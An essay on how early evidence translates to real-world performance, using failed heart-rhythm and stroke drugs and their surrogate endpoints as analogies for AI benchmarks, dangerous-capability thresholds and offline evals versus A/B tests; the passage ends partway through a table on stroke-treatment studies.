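# Extrapolating Early AI Capability Demonstrations: Lessons from Drugs That Failed in Translation

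## Drug trials and AI demonstrations: the background

In medicine, translation means moving a discovery from the laboratory to the treatment of patients. Most candidate drugs fail during this process, and because regulators demand tests at every stage, researchers know a good deal about where and why they fail. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar process. A capability demonstration is early evidence, produced under chosen conditions, that an AI system can do something. It may be a benchmark score, a staged task or a single striking result. Deployed performance is what the system achieves for real users, on real targets and under ordinary conditions. A test's predictive validity is how well its results agree with later results in the setting of interest.

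People who evaluate AI have much less experience with this than people who evaluate drugs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes common rules for a field that it describes as having almost no settled standards. It takes most of these rules from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

### From the cell assay to the pharmacy

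Chemists developing a drug to prevent strokes in people with high blood pressure might start with an assay, a laboratory procedure that measures one activity of a substance. They add the compound to cultured cells and check whether it blocks a receptor that makes arteries tighten. A dish of cells has no liver to break the compound down and no kidneys to clear it, so researchers next test it in rats with high blood pressure. They check for a fall in blood pressure and signs of poisoning, and make a first estimate of the dose. The results may still not hold in people, because a rat may clear the drug at a different rate and its high blood pressure may have a different cause. Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* gives a range of two to six and a half years for this early work.

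Before testing the compound in people, the developer must apply to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes what follows. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months to learn how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. The imaginary compound could fail here if the dose that worked in rats makes people faint. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it for several months to two years. Researchers collect more safety data and refine their questions, but the FDA warns that these trials are too small to show whether a drug does any good.

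A small trial can detect a change in blood pressure much more easily than a reduction in strokes. Suppose that four in every hundred untreated patients would have a stroke during the trial, and that the drug prevents one of those four. With 150 patients in each group, we would expect six strokes without the drug and four or five with it, a difference that chance often produces. Blood pressure changes within weeks in most patients who take an effective drug, so a few hundred patients are enough to detect the change.

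Trial designers therefore distinguish two kinds of endpoint (the precisely defined quantity that a trial sets out to analyse). A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters to the patient, such as survival, disability or, here, a stroke. A surrogate endpoint is a quicker or cheaper measurement that researchers use in its place. The official American glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), notes that a surrogate does not itself measure the benefit of interest; researchers only expect it to predict that benefit. Some surrogates have earned this trust. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) gives blood pressure as an example of one that regulators accept for stroke prevention. Others have not, and the history of heart-rhythm drugs illustrates how researchers tell the two apart.

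Most developers try to prove a drug's benefit in Phase 3, usually with a randomised controlled trial. This assigns participants by chance to an intervention group or a comparison group, which may receive a dummy pill or the existing treatment. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in characteristics nobody recorded, so the drug probably caused any difference in outcomes larger than luck would explain. According to the FDA, Phase 3 trials usually involve 300 to 3,000 people and last one to four years.

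With 1,500 patients in each group, the compound above should lead to 45 strokes, compared with 60 in the control group. Its effect size, meaning how large a difference it makes rather than whether it makes one, is a reduction of one percentage point, or a quarter of the original risk. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds more impressive. Even this trial would leave doubt, because the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from 2.3 percentage points of benefit to 0.3 points of harm. This is one reason some phase 3 trials are far larger, with up to 30,000 people according to the Merck Manuals.

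If the results hold up and the developer has adequate data from two large controlled trials, it can ask for approval. Once approved, the drug goes to patients who are older and sicker than the volunteers, who take other medicines, and who forget their pills. Side effects too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand people may only be found at this stage, which regulators call phase 4.

Attrition is the share of candidates lost between one stage of testing and the next. The FDA reports that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. At those rates, of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven get beyond it. The agency gives no source for these percentages, so they are best read as rough estimates. They also leave out every compound that failed in cells or animals.

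### From a striking result to everyday use

An AI capability can be traced through similar stages. One example is a customer-support agent built on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce its own and can operate other software when connected to it. An engineer pastes in a tangled billing complaint, and the model resolves it on the first attempt. This shows that the model can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. If the engineer tried twenty complaints and shared only the best result, nobody else may ever know.

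The next step is a benchmark, which Nguyen (2026) describes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* as a standard suite of data, tasks and measures of success. The support team might collect 500 old complaints with known correct answers and count how many the model gets right. Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet, so the benchmark stands in for them. Nguyen names two conditions for a good score to be evidence of ability beyond the benchmark. The model must not have seen the test material in training, which is hard to establish when developers train on much of the internet. It must also have learned the intended concept. Some image classifiers, for example, recognise cows far better on grass than on a beach because they have partly learned to recognise grass. Once developers optimise for a score, it can also rise without an improvement in the ability it is meant to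 measure.

After the benchmark, the team tests the agent in a simulated environment. They connect it to a dummy billing system with scripted customers, and it has to look up accounts, ask questions and issue refunds over many steps. Mistakes can now build on one another, as they do in practice. But the customers are more predictable than real ones, and no one loses money.

The next stage is a trial with users. The common form in software is the A/B test, in which a company splits live traffic at random between an old version and a new one. Researchers can also assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare how they do. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, examines when a team can safely skip the A/B test. He uses an AI support agent to show how a trial with users differs from an offline test. The offline test measures whether each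 reply resolves the complaint correctly under company policy, but the company cares about whether the problem stays solved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. The first measure is effectively a surrogate endpoint, and the second corresponds to a clinical endpoint. Drug developers cannot skip this stage, because regulators require trials in people before a drug can be sold.

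| Drug | AI capability | What a good result supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell assay | Single striking result | The effect is possible | Someone may have picked the best case |
| Animal study | Benchmark | The effect recurs under standard conditions | Animals or test tasks differ from the real target |
| Phases 1 and 2 | Simulated environment | The effect survives in something closer to use | Small numbers, surrogate measures, artificial settings |
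| Phase 3 | Randomised trial with users | The intervention changes an outcome that matters | Participants and conditions are still selected |
| Approval and phase 4 | Release and use | Performance under ordinary conditions | Rare harms, new users, unforeseen uses |

The comparison is weakest at the middle stages, because phase 1 trials involve people and simulations do not. Still, researchers have begun to use it seriously. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes evaluating medical language models in stages that follow the phases of clinical trials.

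### Elicitation, uplift and thresholds

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what the model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's list of methods, which includes fine-tuning (further training for the task), setting several agents to work together, and connecting the model to whatever tools help it most. The closest equivalent in medicine is the dose. A trial that gives patients too little of a drug may find no effect, just as a test that gives a model a bare prompt and no tools may find no ability. As Gringras and Salahshoor recount in *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that on certain multi-step tasks, changing the elicitation mattered much more than changing the model version.

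Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists some of the other ways the word is used. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI institute uses the word for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used it for the improvement of one model over the previous one.

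Measuring uplift requires a comparison group without the AI, which is harder to arrange than a group without a drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that people in the comparison group can often use a commercial chatbot at home, and that ordinary search engines now include AI. If the AI helps, either kind of access will make the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift.

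Uplift matters most for dangerous tasks. A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. Under the April 2025 wording, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a revision was under way by August 2026. Other developers have similar schemes. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical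 capability levels, and added a set of "tracked" levels in April 2026.

OpenAI first runs automated tests that measure what it calls proxies for a threshold, which play the same role as surrogates in drug trials. If its internal advisers want more evidence, they can ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The company regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better methods.

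### Two differences, and the question

The pill in the pharmacy contains the same compound that the rats received, so a result from eight years ago still applies to it. AI companies, as Gringras and Salahshoor note, release new models every few weeks or months. A vendor may even update a model halfway through a study. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the language models evaluated in papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. This figure depends heavily on estimated test dates, because fewer than one in five of the papers that they could read in full gave a date. Among 746 papers that did, the gap was 3.52 points. Both figures measure the gap at the time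 of testing, and the delay before publication adds to it.

The other difference is that testers mostly use drug trials to establish whether a benefit is real, and threshold tests to establish whether they can rule out a harm. When a drug trial is too small, it tends to miss the benefit, so the regulator withholds approval and patients continue with their existing treatments. When a threshold test is too weak, it tends to miss the ability, so the developer may release a model with fewer safeguards than it needs. Weak drug safety tests can also miss harms, which makes drug safety testing the closer analogy for dangerous capabilities.

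*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, found that its models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk. The company could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they ended. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that a model had reached a separate threshold, for automated AI research, and that doing so relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

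An early AI demonstration can overstate or understate how well AI will perform in use. It tends to overstate performance if someone chose it for being impressive, or if the test was tidier than the real work. It tends to understate performance if the testers did not elicit the model's full ability, or if a better model has since come out. Both errors can affect the same result. For example, a model may do well on exam questions that overstate its ability while its testers leave out tools that would have made it far more capable. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, but cases where people later measured performance in use may show their relative size.

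## Heart-rhythm drugs and surrogate endpoints

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle and can damage the electrical system that keeps the heart in rhythm. Many survivors have extra beats, in which one of the lower chambers, or ventricles, contracts before it has filled. These beats often cause no symptoms, but they worried doctors in the 1980s. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping blood and the patient dies within minutes. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with more extra beats died at about four times the rate of others.

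Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias (rhythm disturbances) and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also used them widely against extra beats that seemed harmless. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989. Doctors reasoned that extra beats lead to sudden death, so a drug that stops the beats should prevent some deaths. They used the number of extra beats as a surrogate endpoint for survival.

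There was already some evidence against this. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, notes that among drugs that act on heart rhythm, only beta-blockers had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and beta-blockers have many other effects. Trials of the other drugs had found no significant benefit. Believers could discount these results because most of the trials were small, did not select patients with frequent extra beats, and may have used the wrong drugs or doses. Commercial pressure also favoured the drugs. Maloney, a cardiologist, wrote that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known tendency to cause arrhythmias.

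### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study with about 500 patients. The pilot confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and that patients would keep taking them, but it was too small to measure any effect on deaths. The full trial, CAST, began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients and three years of follow-up. It tested encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, in heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

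Before randomisation, doctors tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. About 75% of the first 2,309 recruits passed this stage. Every randomised patient had therefore already improved on the surrogate endpoint, so the drugs should have reduced deaths in this group if suppressing extra beats saved lives.

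The investigators planned a one-sided statistical test, which would look only for a benefit. They expected 11% of patients to die suddenly over three years and wanted a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in those deaths. An independent monitoring board, which could see the results as they accumulated, demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added a warning line for harm. DeMets and Friedman write that the board did not expect this line to matter.

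In September 1988 the board saw early results for 1,147 patients, with the groups labelled only X and Y. Three of the 576 patients in one group had died suddenly, as had 19 of the 571 in the other. The board chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs, because these 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected by the end of the trial. The imbalance had crossed the warning line, but it would not have done so if every clinic had reported promptly, because the complete count at that date was 10 deaths in the first group and 22 in the second.

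By April 1989 the difference was clear, and the board stopped the use of encainide and flecainide. The *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final count, which DeMets and Friedman reproduce, added late reports and divided the events by cause.

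| Death or cardiac arrest, by cause | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Eight of these 89 patients survived because doctors resuscitated them, seven in the drug group and one in the placebo group. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts survival at one year at 95% on placebo and 90% on the drugs, or about one extra death for every 20 people treated. This rate cannot be used to calculate how many of the 200,000 people taking the drugs in 1989 died from them, because many were unlike the trial's patients.

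The investigators never established how the drugs killed. Milder problems such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for those would have had little warning.

Moricizine remained in the trial. It was less effective at suppressing extra beats and chemically different from the other two drugs, and the few deaths so far slightly favoured it. But the board had noticed that every patient took an active drug during the opening stage, when doctors tried out the drugs, so nobody could tell whether the deaths at that stage were unusual. The follow-on trial randomly assigned patients to moricizine or a placebo for the first two weeks. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes other changes, including a higher permitted dose and the selection of patients with weaker hearts. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients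 on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three of 660 without it, so the stage doctors had used to check the surrogate was itself dangerous. The investigators stopped this trial too, in 1991.

The trial tested these drugs in a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that cardiologists later applied the result to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom they had no direct evidence. The *Preliminary report* had left open whether the result applied to other patients.

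### How a correlated measure can mislead

Extra beats were linked to death, and the drugs suppressed them, but neither fact shows that suppressing the beats prevents death. In discussing cancer trials, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* cites Fleming and DeMets's summary of this problem, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". In 1996 they described four ways a surrogate can fail, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

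The surrogate may not be on the causal pathway of the disease. Smokers often have yellow fingers and a high risk of lung cancer, but bleaching their fingers would not protect their lungs. Extra heartbeats may be similar if they are mainly a sign of badly damaged heart muscle and the damage itself causes the deaths.

A disease may also have several causal pathways, and a treatment may affect only the one that involves the surrogate. A drug could then prevent deaths caused by extra heartbeats but few of the others. The surrogate would overstate the drug's benefit, though the drug would still help.

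A surrogate endpoint can also fail to show a real benefit if the treatment works through a pathway that bypasses it. Beta-blockers are probably an example. Maloney notes that they improved survival after a heart attack in a way that seemed unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A developer who judged heart drugs only by the number of extra beats could have rejected beta-blockers and chosen drugs that killed patients.

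Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process. This is the most likely explanation for encainide and flecainide, since doctors already knew that the drugs could cause dangerous rhythms. Counting the beats that the drugs removed could not measure this harm. Similarly, hormone replacement therapy improved women's cholesterol levels, which usually goes with a lower risk of heart disease, but a randomised trial found that it increased heart problems.

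Blood pressure has a much better record as a surrogate for stroke. It has a plausible causal role, since high pressure damages arteries, but extra beats had a plausible causal role too. The stronger evidence is that large trials have found fewer strokes both with drugs that lower blood pressure by removing salt and water and with drugs that lower it by relaxing the arteries. If the benefit came from some other property of one drug, we would not expect it to recur among drugs that work so differently. Still, a good result on blood pressure doesn't show whether a new pill damages the liver.

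### From Prentice's criteria to regression across trials

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate. Roughly, a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the four conditions that he used to check this:

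1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the true outcome.

If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, the last condition is P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S), which means that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. A patient with few extra beats because of flecainide would need the same outlook as one with equally few beats and no drug.

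Buyse and Molenberghs applied the conditions to a trial of interferon in 190 people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The true outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year. The proposed surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. The surrogate predicted the true outcome well. Of the patients who had lost two lines at six months, 80% had lost three by the end of the year, compared with 17% of the rest. Interferon was harmful on both measures. At one year, 54% of the patients who took it had lost three lines, compared with 38% on placebo.

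The surrogate comfortably meets the first three conditions. To test the fourth, the two statisticians adjusted for the surrogate and found that interferon's effect was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the surrogate meets the condition, because a trial of 190 people could easily miss a remaining effect. Researchers would have to prove that the remaining effect is exactly zero, which they cannot do with any finite amount of data. The condition is also too strict, because a surrogate that captures most of a treatment's effect could still be useful.

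Other statisticians had therefore proposed estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. For interferon, the estimate was 45%, with a confidence interval from below zero to 435%. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the interval would have narrowed to between 22% and 75%. A precise estimate requires a treatment whose effect on the true outcome is already very well established, in which case the surrogate is no longer needed.

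Buyse and Molenberghs suggested asking separately how closely the surrogate and the outcome agree in individual patients, after allowing for treatment, and how large the treatment's effect on the outcome is relative to its effect on the surrogate. For interferon, the ratio of the two effects was 0.94, so they were almost equal. But one trial cannot show whether the ratio would be the same for the next treatment.

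That takes many trials, each with an effect on the surrogate (s) and an effect on the true outcome (y). Researchers plot every trial as a point and fit a line:

y = a + b × s + error

A surrogate has trial-level surrogacy if treatments' effects on it predict their effects on the outcome across trials. The usual measure is the trial-level R-squared, the share of the variation in outcome effects that a line fitted to the trials accounts for. It ranges from 0, where a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict its effect on the outcome, to 1, where every trial lies on the line.

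Even when the line fits the trials well, a small effect on the surrogate may not be enough to predict a benefit. Suppose strokes fall by 2.5% for each point a drug lowers blood pressure, and 95% of trials fall within ten percentage points of this prediction. A drug that lowers pressure by two points should cut strokes by 5%, but the plausible range runs from a 15% reduction to a 5% increase. The drug would have to lower pressure by more than four points for the whole range to show a benefit. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. It is often more useful than R-squared because developers can use it to judge whether a change in the surrogate is large enough to justify a decision.

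Cancer researchers have used this approach widely, because survival takes years to measure and regulators often approve cancer drugs on earlier signs such as tumour shrinkage. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that proposed surrogates in cancer usually predict how long individual patients live, but less often predict a drug's effect on survival in a trial. Patients whose tumours disappear tend to live longer, but a drug that makes more tumours disappear does not reliably extend survival. The paper argues that this needs no special biological explanation, because the drug may affect survival directly, other patient characteristics may influence both measures, and doctors may change the treatment after seeing the surrogate result.

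### Each change to an AI product as a trial

Developers of AI products often have the data for such a regression, because they make many changes, such as rewriting a prompt or replacing the model, and A/B test some of them. Schultzberg (October 2026) treats each change as a trial, in which s is its effect on the score from an offline evaluation, or eval, and y is its effect on users.

He separates four claims that people make when they call an eval valid. The examples below use the customer-support agent from the previous section.

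| Claim | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output level | The eval agrees with people about individual outputs | An automated judge and a human reviewer approve the same replies |
| Cross-system | The eval ranks different models as people do | The model with the top score is also the one that reviewers prefer |
| Unit level | For each user, a change affects the outcome only through the eval score | Users with equally good replies do equally well under the old and new versions |
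| Trial level | Across changes, effects on the eval predict effects on users | Changes that raise the score more also solve more customers' problems |

Most validation work establishes the claims in the first two rows, but a decision to release a change without an A/B test depends on the claim in the last row. The unit-level claim is essentially Prentice's fourth condition. An offline eval offers no natural way to check it, because the eval scores the system's replies while the A/B test measures people.

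Schultzberg proves that neither the unit-level claim nor the trial-level claim implies the other. Suppose that every change raises the score, but half do so in a way that pleases users and half in a way that annoys them. The whole effect could pass through the score in every trial, as Prentice required, yet a higher score would not show whether the next change would help. Conversely, a score that measures quality noisily may miss part of the effect on each user even though its average effect exactly matches the effect on users. Checking how individual outputs relate to individual outcomes therefore cannot replace a record of past changes.

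### When a score is good enough to act on

With such a record, a team can estimate the risk of being wrong. Let x be the measured gain on the eval, Y the true effect on users, and α the largest risk that the team will accept. Schultzberg's rule is:

- release the change if P(Y ≤ 0 | x) ≤ α
- drop the change if P(Y > 0 | x) ≤ α
- otherwise, run an A/B test

He illustrates it with invented figures for the support agent. Across changes, the standard deviation of true effects is two percentage points on the eval and 0.3 points on the share of problems solved. The trial-level R-squared is 0.6, and each eval result has a standard error of one point. If the team accepts a 10% risk, it can release a change that gains at least 2.94 points on the eval, which is the surrogate threshold effect. The model predicts that a change at this threshold will raise the share of problems solved by about 0.28 percentage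 points, with a one in ten chance of no benefit or some harm. The team can drop changes that lose more than 3.02 points and must test everything in between.

Even with this fairly strong relationship, the team can make only about 20% of decisions from the eval alone. If R-squared fell to 0.3, the threshold for release would rise to 4.84 points. These calculations assume that the effects follow a normal distribution whose parameters the team knows exactly. In simulations where a team estimated the parameters from a record of 100 past changes and aimed for a 5% error rate, one record in five produced a rule with an error rate above 5%. With 400 past changes, 6% of records did.

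The past record can also make a good eval look poor. Both measurements contain random error, which increases the scatter without strengthening the relationship. The R-squared that a team calculates directly from its records tends towards:

observed R² = (reliability of the eval effects) × (reliability of the user effects) × (true R²)

Reliability is the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences between changes. In the example, the true eval effects have a variance of 4 and the error adds 1, so their reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The true user effects have a variance of 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, so their reliability is 0.5. The true R-squared of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful eval. Because it knows roughly how noisy each test was, it can subtract the error variances and recover a figure close to 0.6.

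This correction can mislead in the other direction. If the team calculates the eval score and the user outcome from the same sessions, their errors may be correlated and look like a real relationship. In one simulation, errors with a correlation of 0.5 made a true R-squared of 0.6 appear as 0.98. A record that contains only changes that passed an earlier screen can also make the eval falsely appear to be a perfect surrogate. This problem is related to those that arise when researchers single out large results.

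Combining different kinds of change can also make a score look more predictive than it is. Suppose that model replacements usually improve both the score and users' experience, while prompt edits do little for either. A line fitted to all the changes will slope upward even if the score predicts nothing within each group. Schultzberg constructs a case in which two kinds of change each have an R-squared of zero but together have one of 0.81. He considers benchmark comparisons across whole models an extreme form of this mistake, because the models differ so much in ability. Such comparisons may still help to predict what a far more capable model will do, but they are weak evidence that a two-point gain from the next update will matter to users. This applies both to coding agents that pass more tests and to medical chatbots that score higher in exams.

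### Judges that treat the two versions differently

Many evals use a language model to grade the outputs. If this model makes mistakes at the same rate for the old and new versions, the measured effect shrinks but keeps its sign. Schultzberg's example is a judge that accepts 90% of good replies and rejects 95% of bad ones. It multiplies every true difference by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, so a real gain of two points is measured as 1.7.

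The result is much worse if the judge handles the two versions differently. Suppose the new version produces good replies 65% of the time, and its style makes the judge three percentage points less likely to recognise them. This removes 1.95 points (0.03 × 65) from the new version's score, so the real gain of two points now appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

Adding test questions makes the biased estimate more precise but does not correct it. The bias can also favour the new version. One known cause is that language models tend to score their own text higher, so replacing the underlying model could change the score even if quality stayed the same. To detect the bias, people need to grade a sample of outputs from both versions, because checking the judge against human graders on the old version alone would miss it.

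### A test on headlines

Schultzberg applied the method to data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article by showing them to visitors at random. He started with 4,873 of the 32,487 experiments in the public archive and kept 183 after removing those affected by a known fault in the randomisation and those with too few views. Each supplied one change of headline. The eval was a rating by the language model GPT-4o-mini of how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

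Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. Noise could therefore hide only about a third of the R-squared, which was still just 0.023 after correction. The rule required a gain of 134 points to choose a headline without a live test, but the scale allows a gain of at most 100, so all 183 changes needed an A/B test. When Schultzberg divided the headlines into ten types, the highest R-squared was 0.15, but each type had at most 27 changes and none showed a clear relationship.

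The low figure is not surprising, since a headline can attract clicks by leaving out exactly what the judge scored highly. It shows that a team can measure something precisely and still learn almost nothing about the outcome it cares about. It does not show how well evals predict results for AI products, because the data come from headline tests rather than deployed language models, and an eval designed to predict clicks might have done better. The support-agent figures are invented, so they cannot show this either. Schultzberg cites one team that has begun to compare judge scores with business results across versions of a customer-support agent. More comparisons of this kind would show whether an R-squared of 0.6 is realistic.

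### What a team can no longer see

Doctors who prescribed flecainide after heart attacks had little chance of noticing the harm themselves. Some of their patients would have died anyway, and the doctors had no placebo group for comparison. A product team puts itself in a similar position when it starts releasing the changes with the highest eval scores without measuring their effects on users, and runs A/B tests only on the uncertain cases.

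The relationship between eval scores and benefits to users can weaken once developers optimise for the score. Schultzberg simulated a product for which, after a certain date, the largest eval gains came with smaller benefits and eventually harm. The team had accepted a 10% risk, but 31% of the changes it released without a test failed to help users or made things worse. That was about six bad releases in every batch of 150 candidates. The remaining A/B tests showed almost no sign of the problem, and a statistical monitor of those tests raised an alarm in only 1.7% of runs.

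His remedy is to keep A/B testing a random sample of the changes that the team would otherwise release untested. When the simulated team tested 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four batches. The tests need not delay a release, because the team can launch a change and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison.

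## Stroke drugs and the loss of candidates between animals and patients

Most strokes start when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. The tissue beyond the clot runs short of oxygen and dies over the following hours, leaving a dead area called an infarct. Researchers have tested hundreds of neuroprotective drugs, meant to keep brain cells alive until blood returns. NXY-059 had some of the best evidence. It neutralises free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells in injured tissue.

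In 1999 the Stroke Academic Industry Roundtable, a group of academics and drug companies, published a list of the animal evidence a stroke drug should have before trials in people. The list included experiments in at least two laboratories, in both sexes and in primates, with random assignment and blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals receive the drug). *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* (Macleod et al., 2008) found that the published studies of NXY-059 together met every item. Researchers had tested the drug in mice, rats, rabbits and marmosets (small monkeys). In the nine publications that reported infarct size, covering 408 animals, the drug reduced it by an average of 43% (95% confidence interval 35% to 53%).

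### Two trials in patients

Lees, Zivin and colleagues (2006) ran the first large trial, SAINT I. They randomly assigned 1,722 patients to NXY-059 or a placebo within six hours of a stroke and measured disability 90 days later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 5 (bedridden). The odds of a better score were 20% higher with the drug (odds ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.42). But patients on the drug did no better on a neurological examination (a difference of 0.1 points) and showed no clear advantage in everyday activities.

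The second trial, SAINT II, was almost twice as large, with 3,306 patients. Shuaib, Lees and colleagues (2007) reported in *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* that the drug had no benefit on disability (odds ratio 0.94, 0.83 to 1.06) or any secondary measure. The same proportion of patients died in each group. They concluded that the drug does not work when given within six hours of a stroke.

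According to *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* (2023), SAINT I is the only randomised trial of a neuroprotective drug with a positive main result. Luck is a plausible explanation, because researchers had tried about 100 stroke drugs in people by 2007, and we would expect a few narrowly positive results even if none of the drugs worked.

### Why the animal results were too good

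Macleod and colleagues compared experiments that reported various safeguards with those that did not.

| Feature of the experiment | Reduction in infarct with it | Reduction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 20% | 53% |
| Researchers unaware of the animal's group when causing the stroke | 25% | 54% |
| Animals with high blood pressure | 18% | 48% |

Only three of the nine publications reported random assignment. Five reported that the person causing the stroke did not know which animals would get the drug. A researcher who knows can unintentionally cause slightly milder strokes in those animals. Four reported that the person measuring the infarct was blinded, although this made no significant difference to the result. The evidence had passed the 1999 checklist because each requirement was met in at least one study, but only one publication met all the requirements for quality.

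The animals also differed from the patients. About 77% of patients in SAINT II had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals. *Beyond Recanalization* (2026) notes that researchers developed many stroke drugs in young, healthy male rodents, while patients tend to be older and often have diabetes, heart disease or kidney disease.

The animals were also treated earlier, half of them within 145 minutes, while patients in SAINT II waited 228 minutes on average. In rabbits, the drug improved behaviour when given early, but not after a delay of three hours or more. Most of the animal studies measured infarct size, whereas the trials measured disability. Infarct size was therefore a surrogate endpoint, and nobody had established that shrinking a rat's infarct by a given amount would reduce disability in a person.

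Poor methods probably don't explain the whole failure, because even the randomised experiments found a reduction of about 20%. The comparisons in the table also rest on a few studies that differed in several ways at once. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* (2024) suggests a biological explanation. In most animal experiments, researchers reopen the artery and then give the drug, so the drug can help only if the infarct keeps growing after blood returns. If infarcts grow less at this stage in people than in rodents, there is less damage for a drug to prevent.

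### Thirty-seven stroke treatments

NXY-059 was a typical case. In *Why Most Acute Stroke Studies Are Positive in Animals but Not in Patients*, Schmidt-Pogoda, Bonberg and colleagues (2020) collected every phase 3 trial of a medical treatment for this kind of stroke, along with the earlier studies behind those trials. Their collection covered 37 treatments.

| Stage | Number of studies | Positive studies | Average effect (1 means no effect, lower is better) |
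|---|---|---|---|
| Animal experiments | 209 | 69% | 0.76 |
| Early clinical trials | 75 | 32% | 0.87 |
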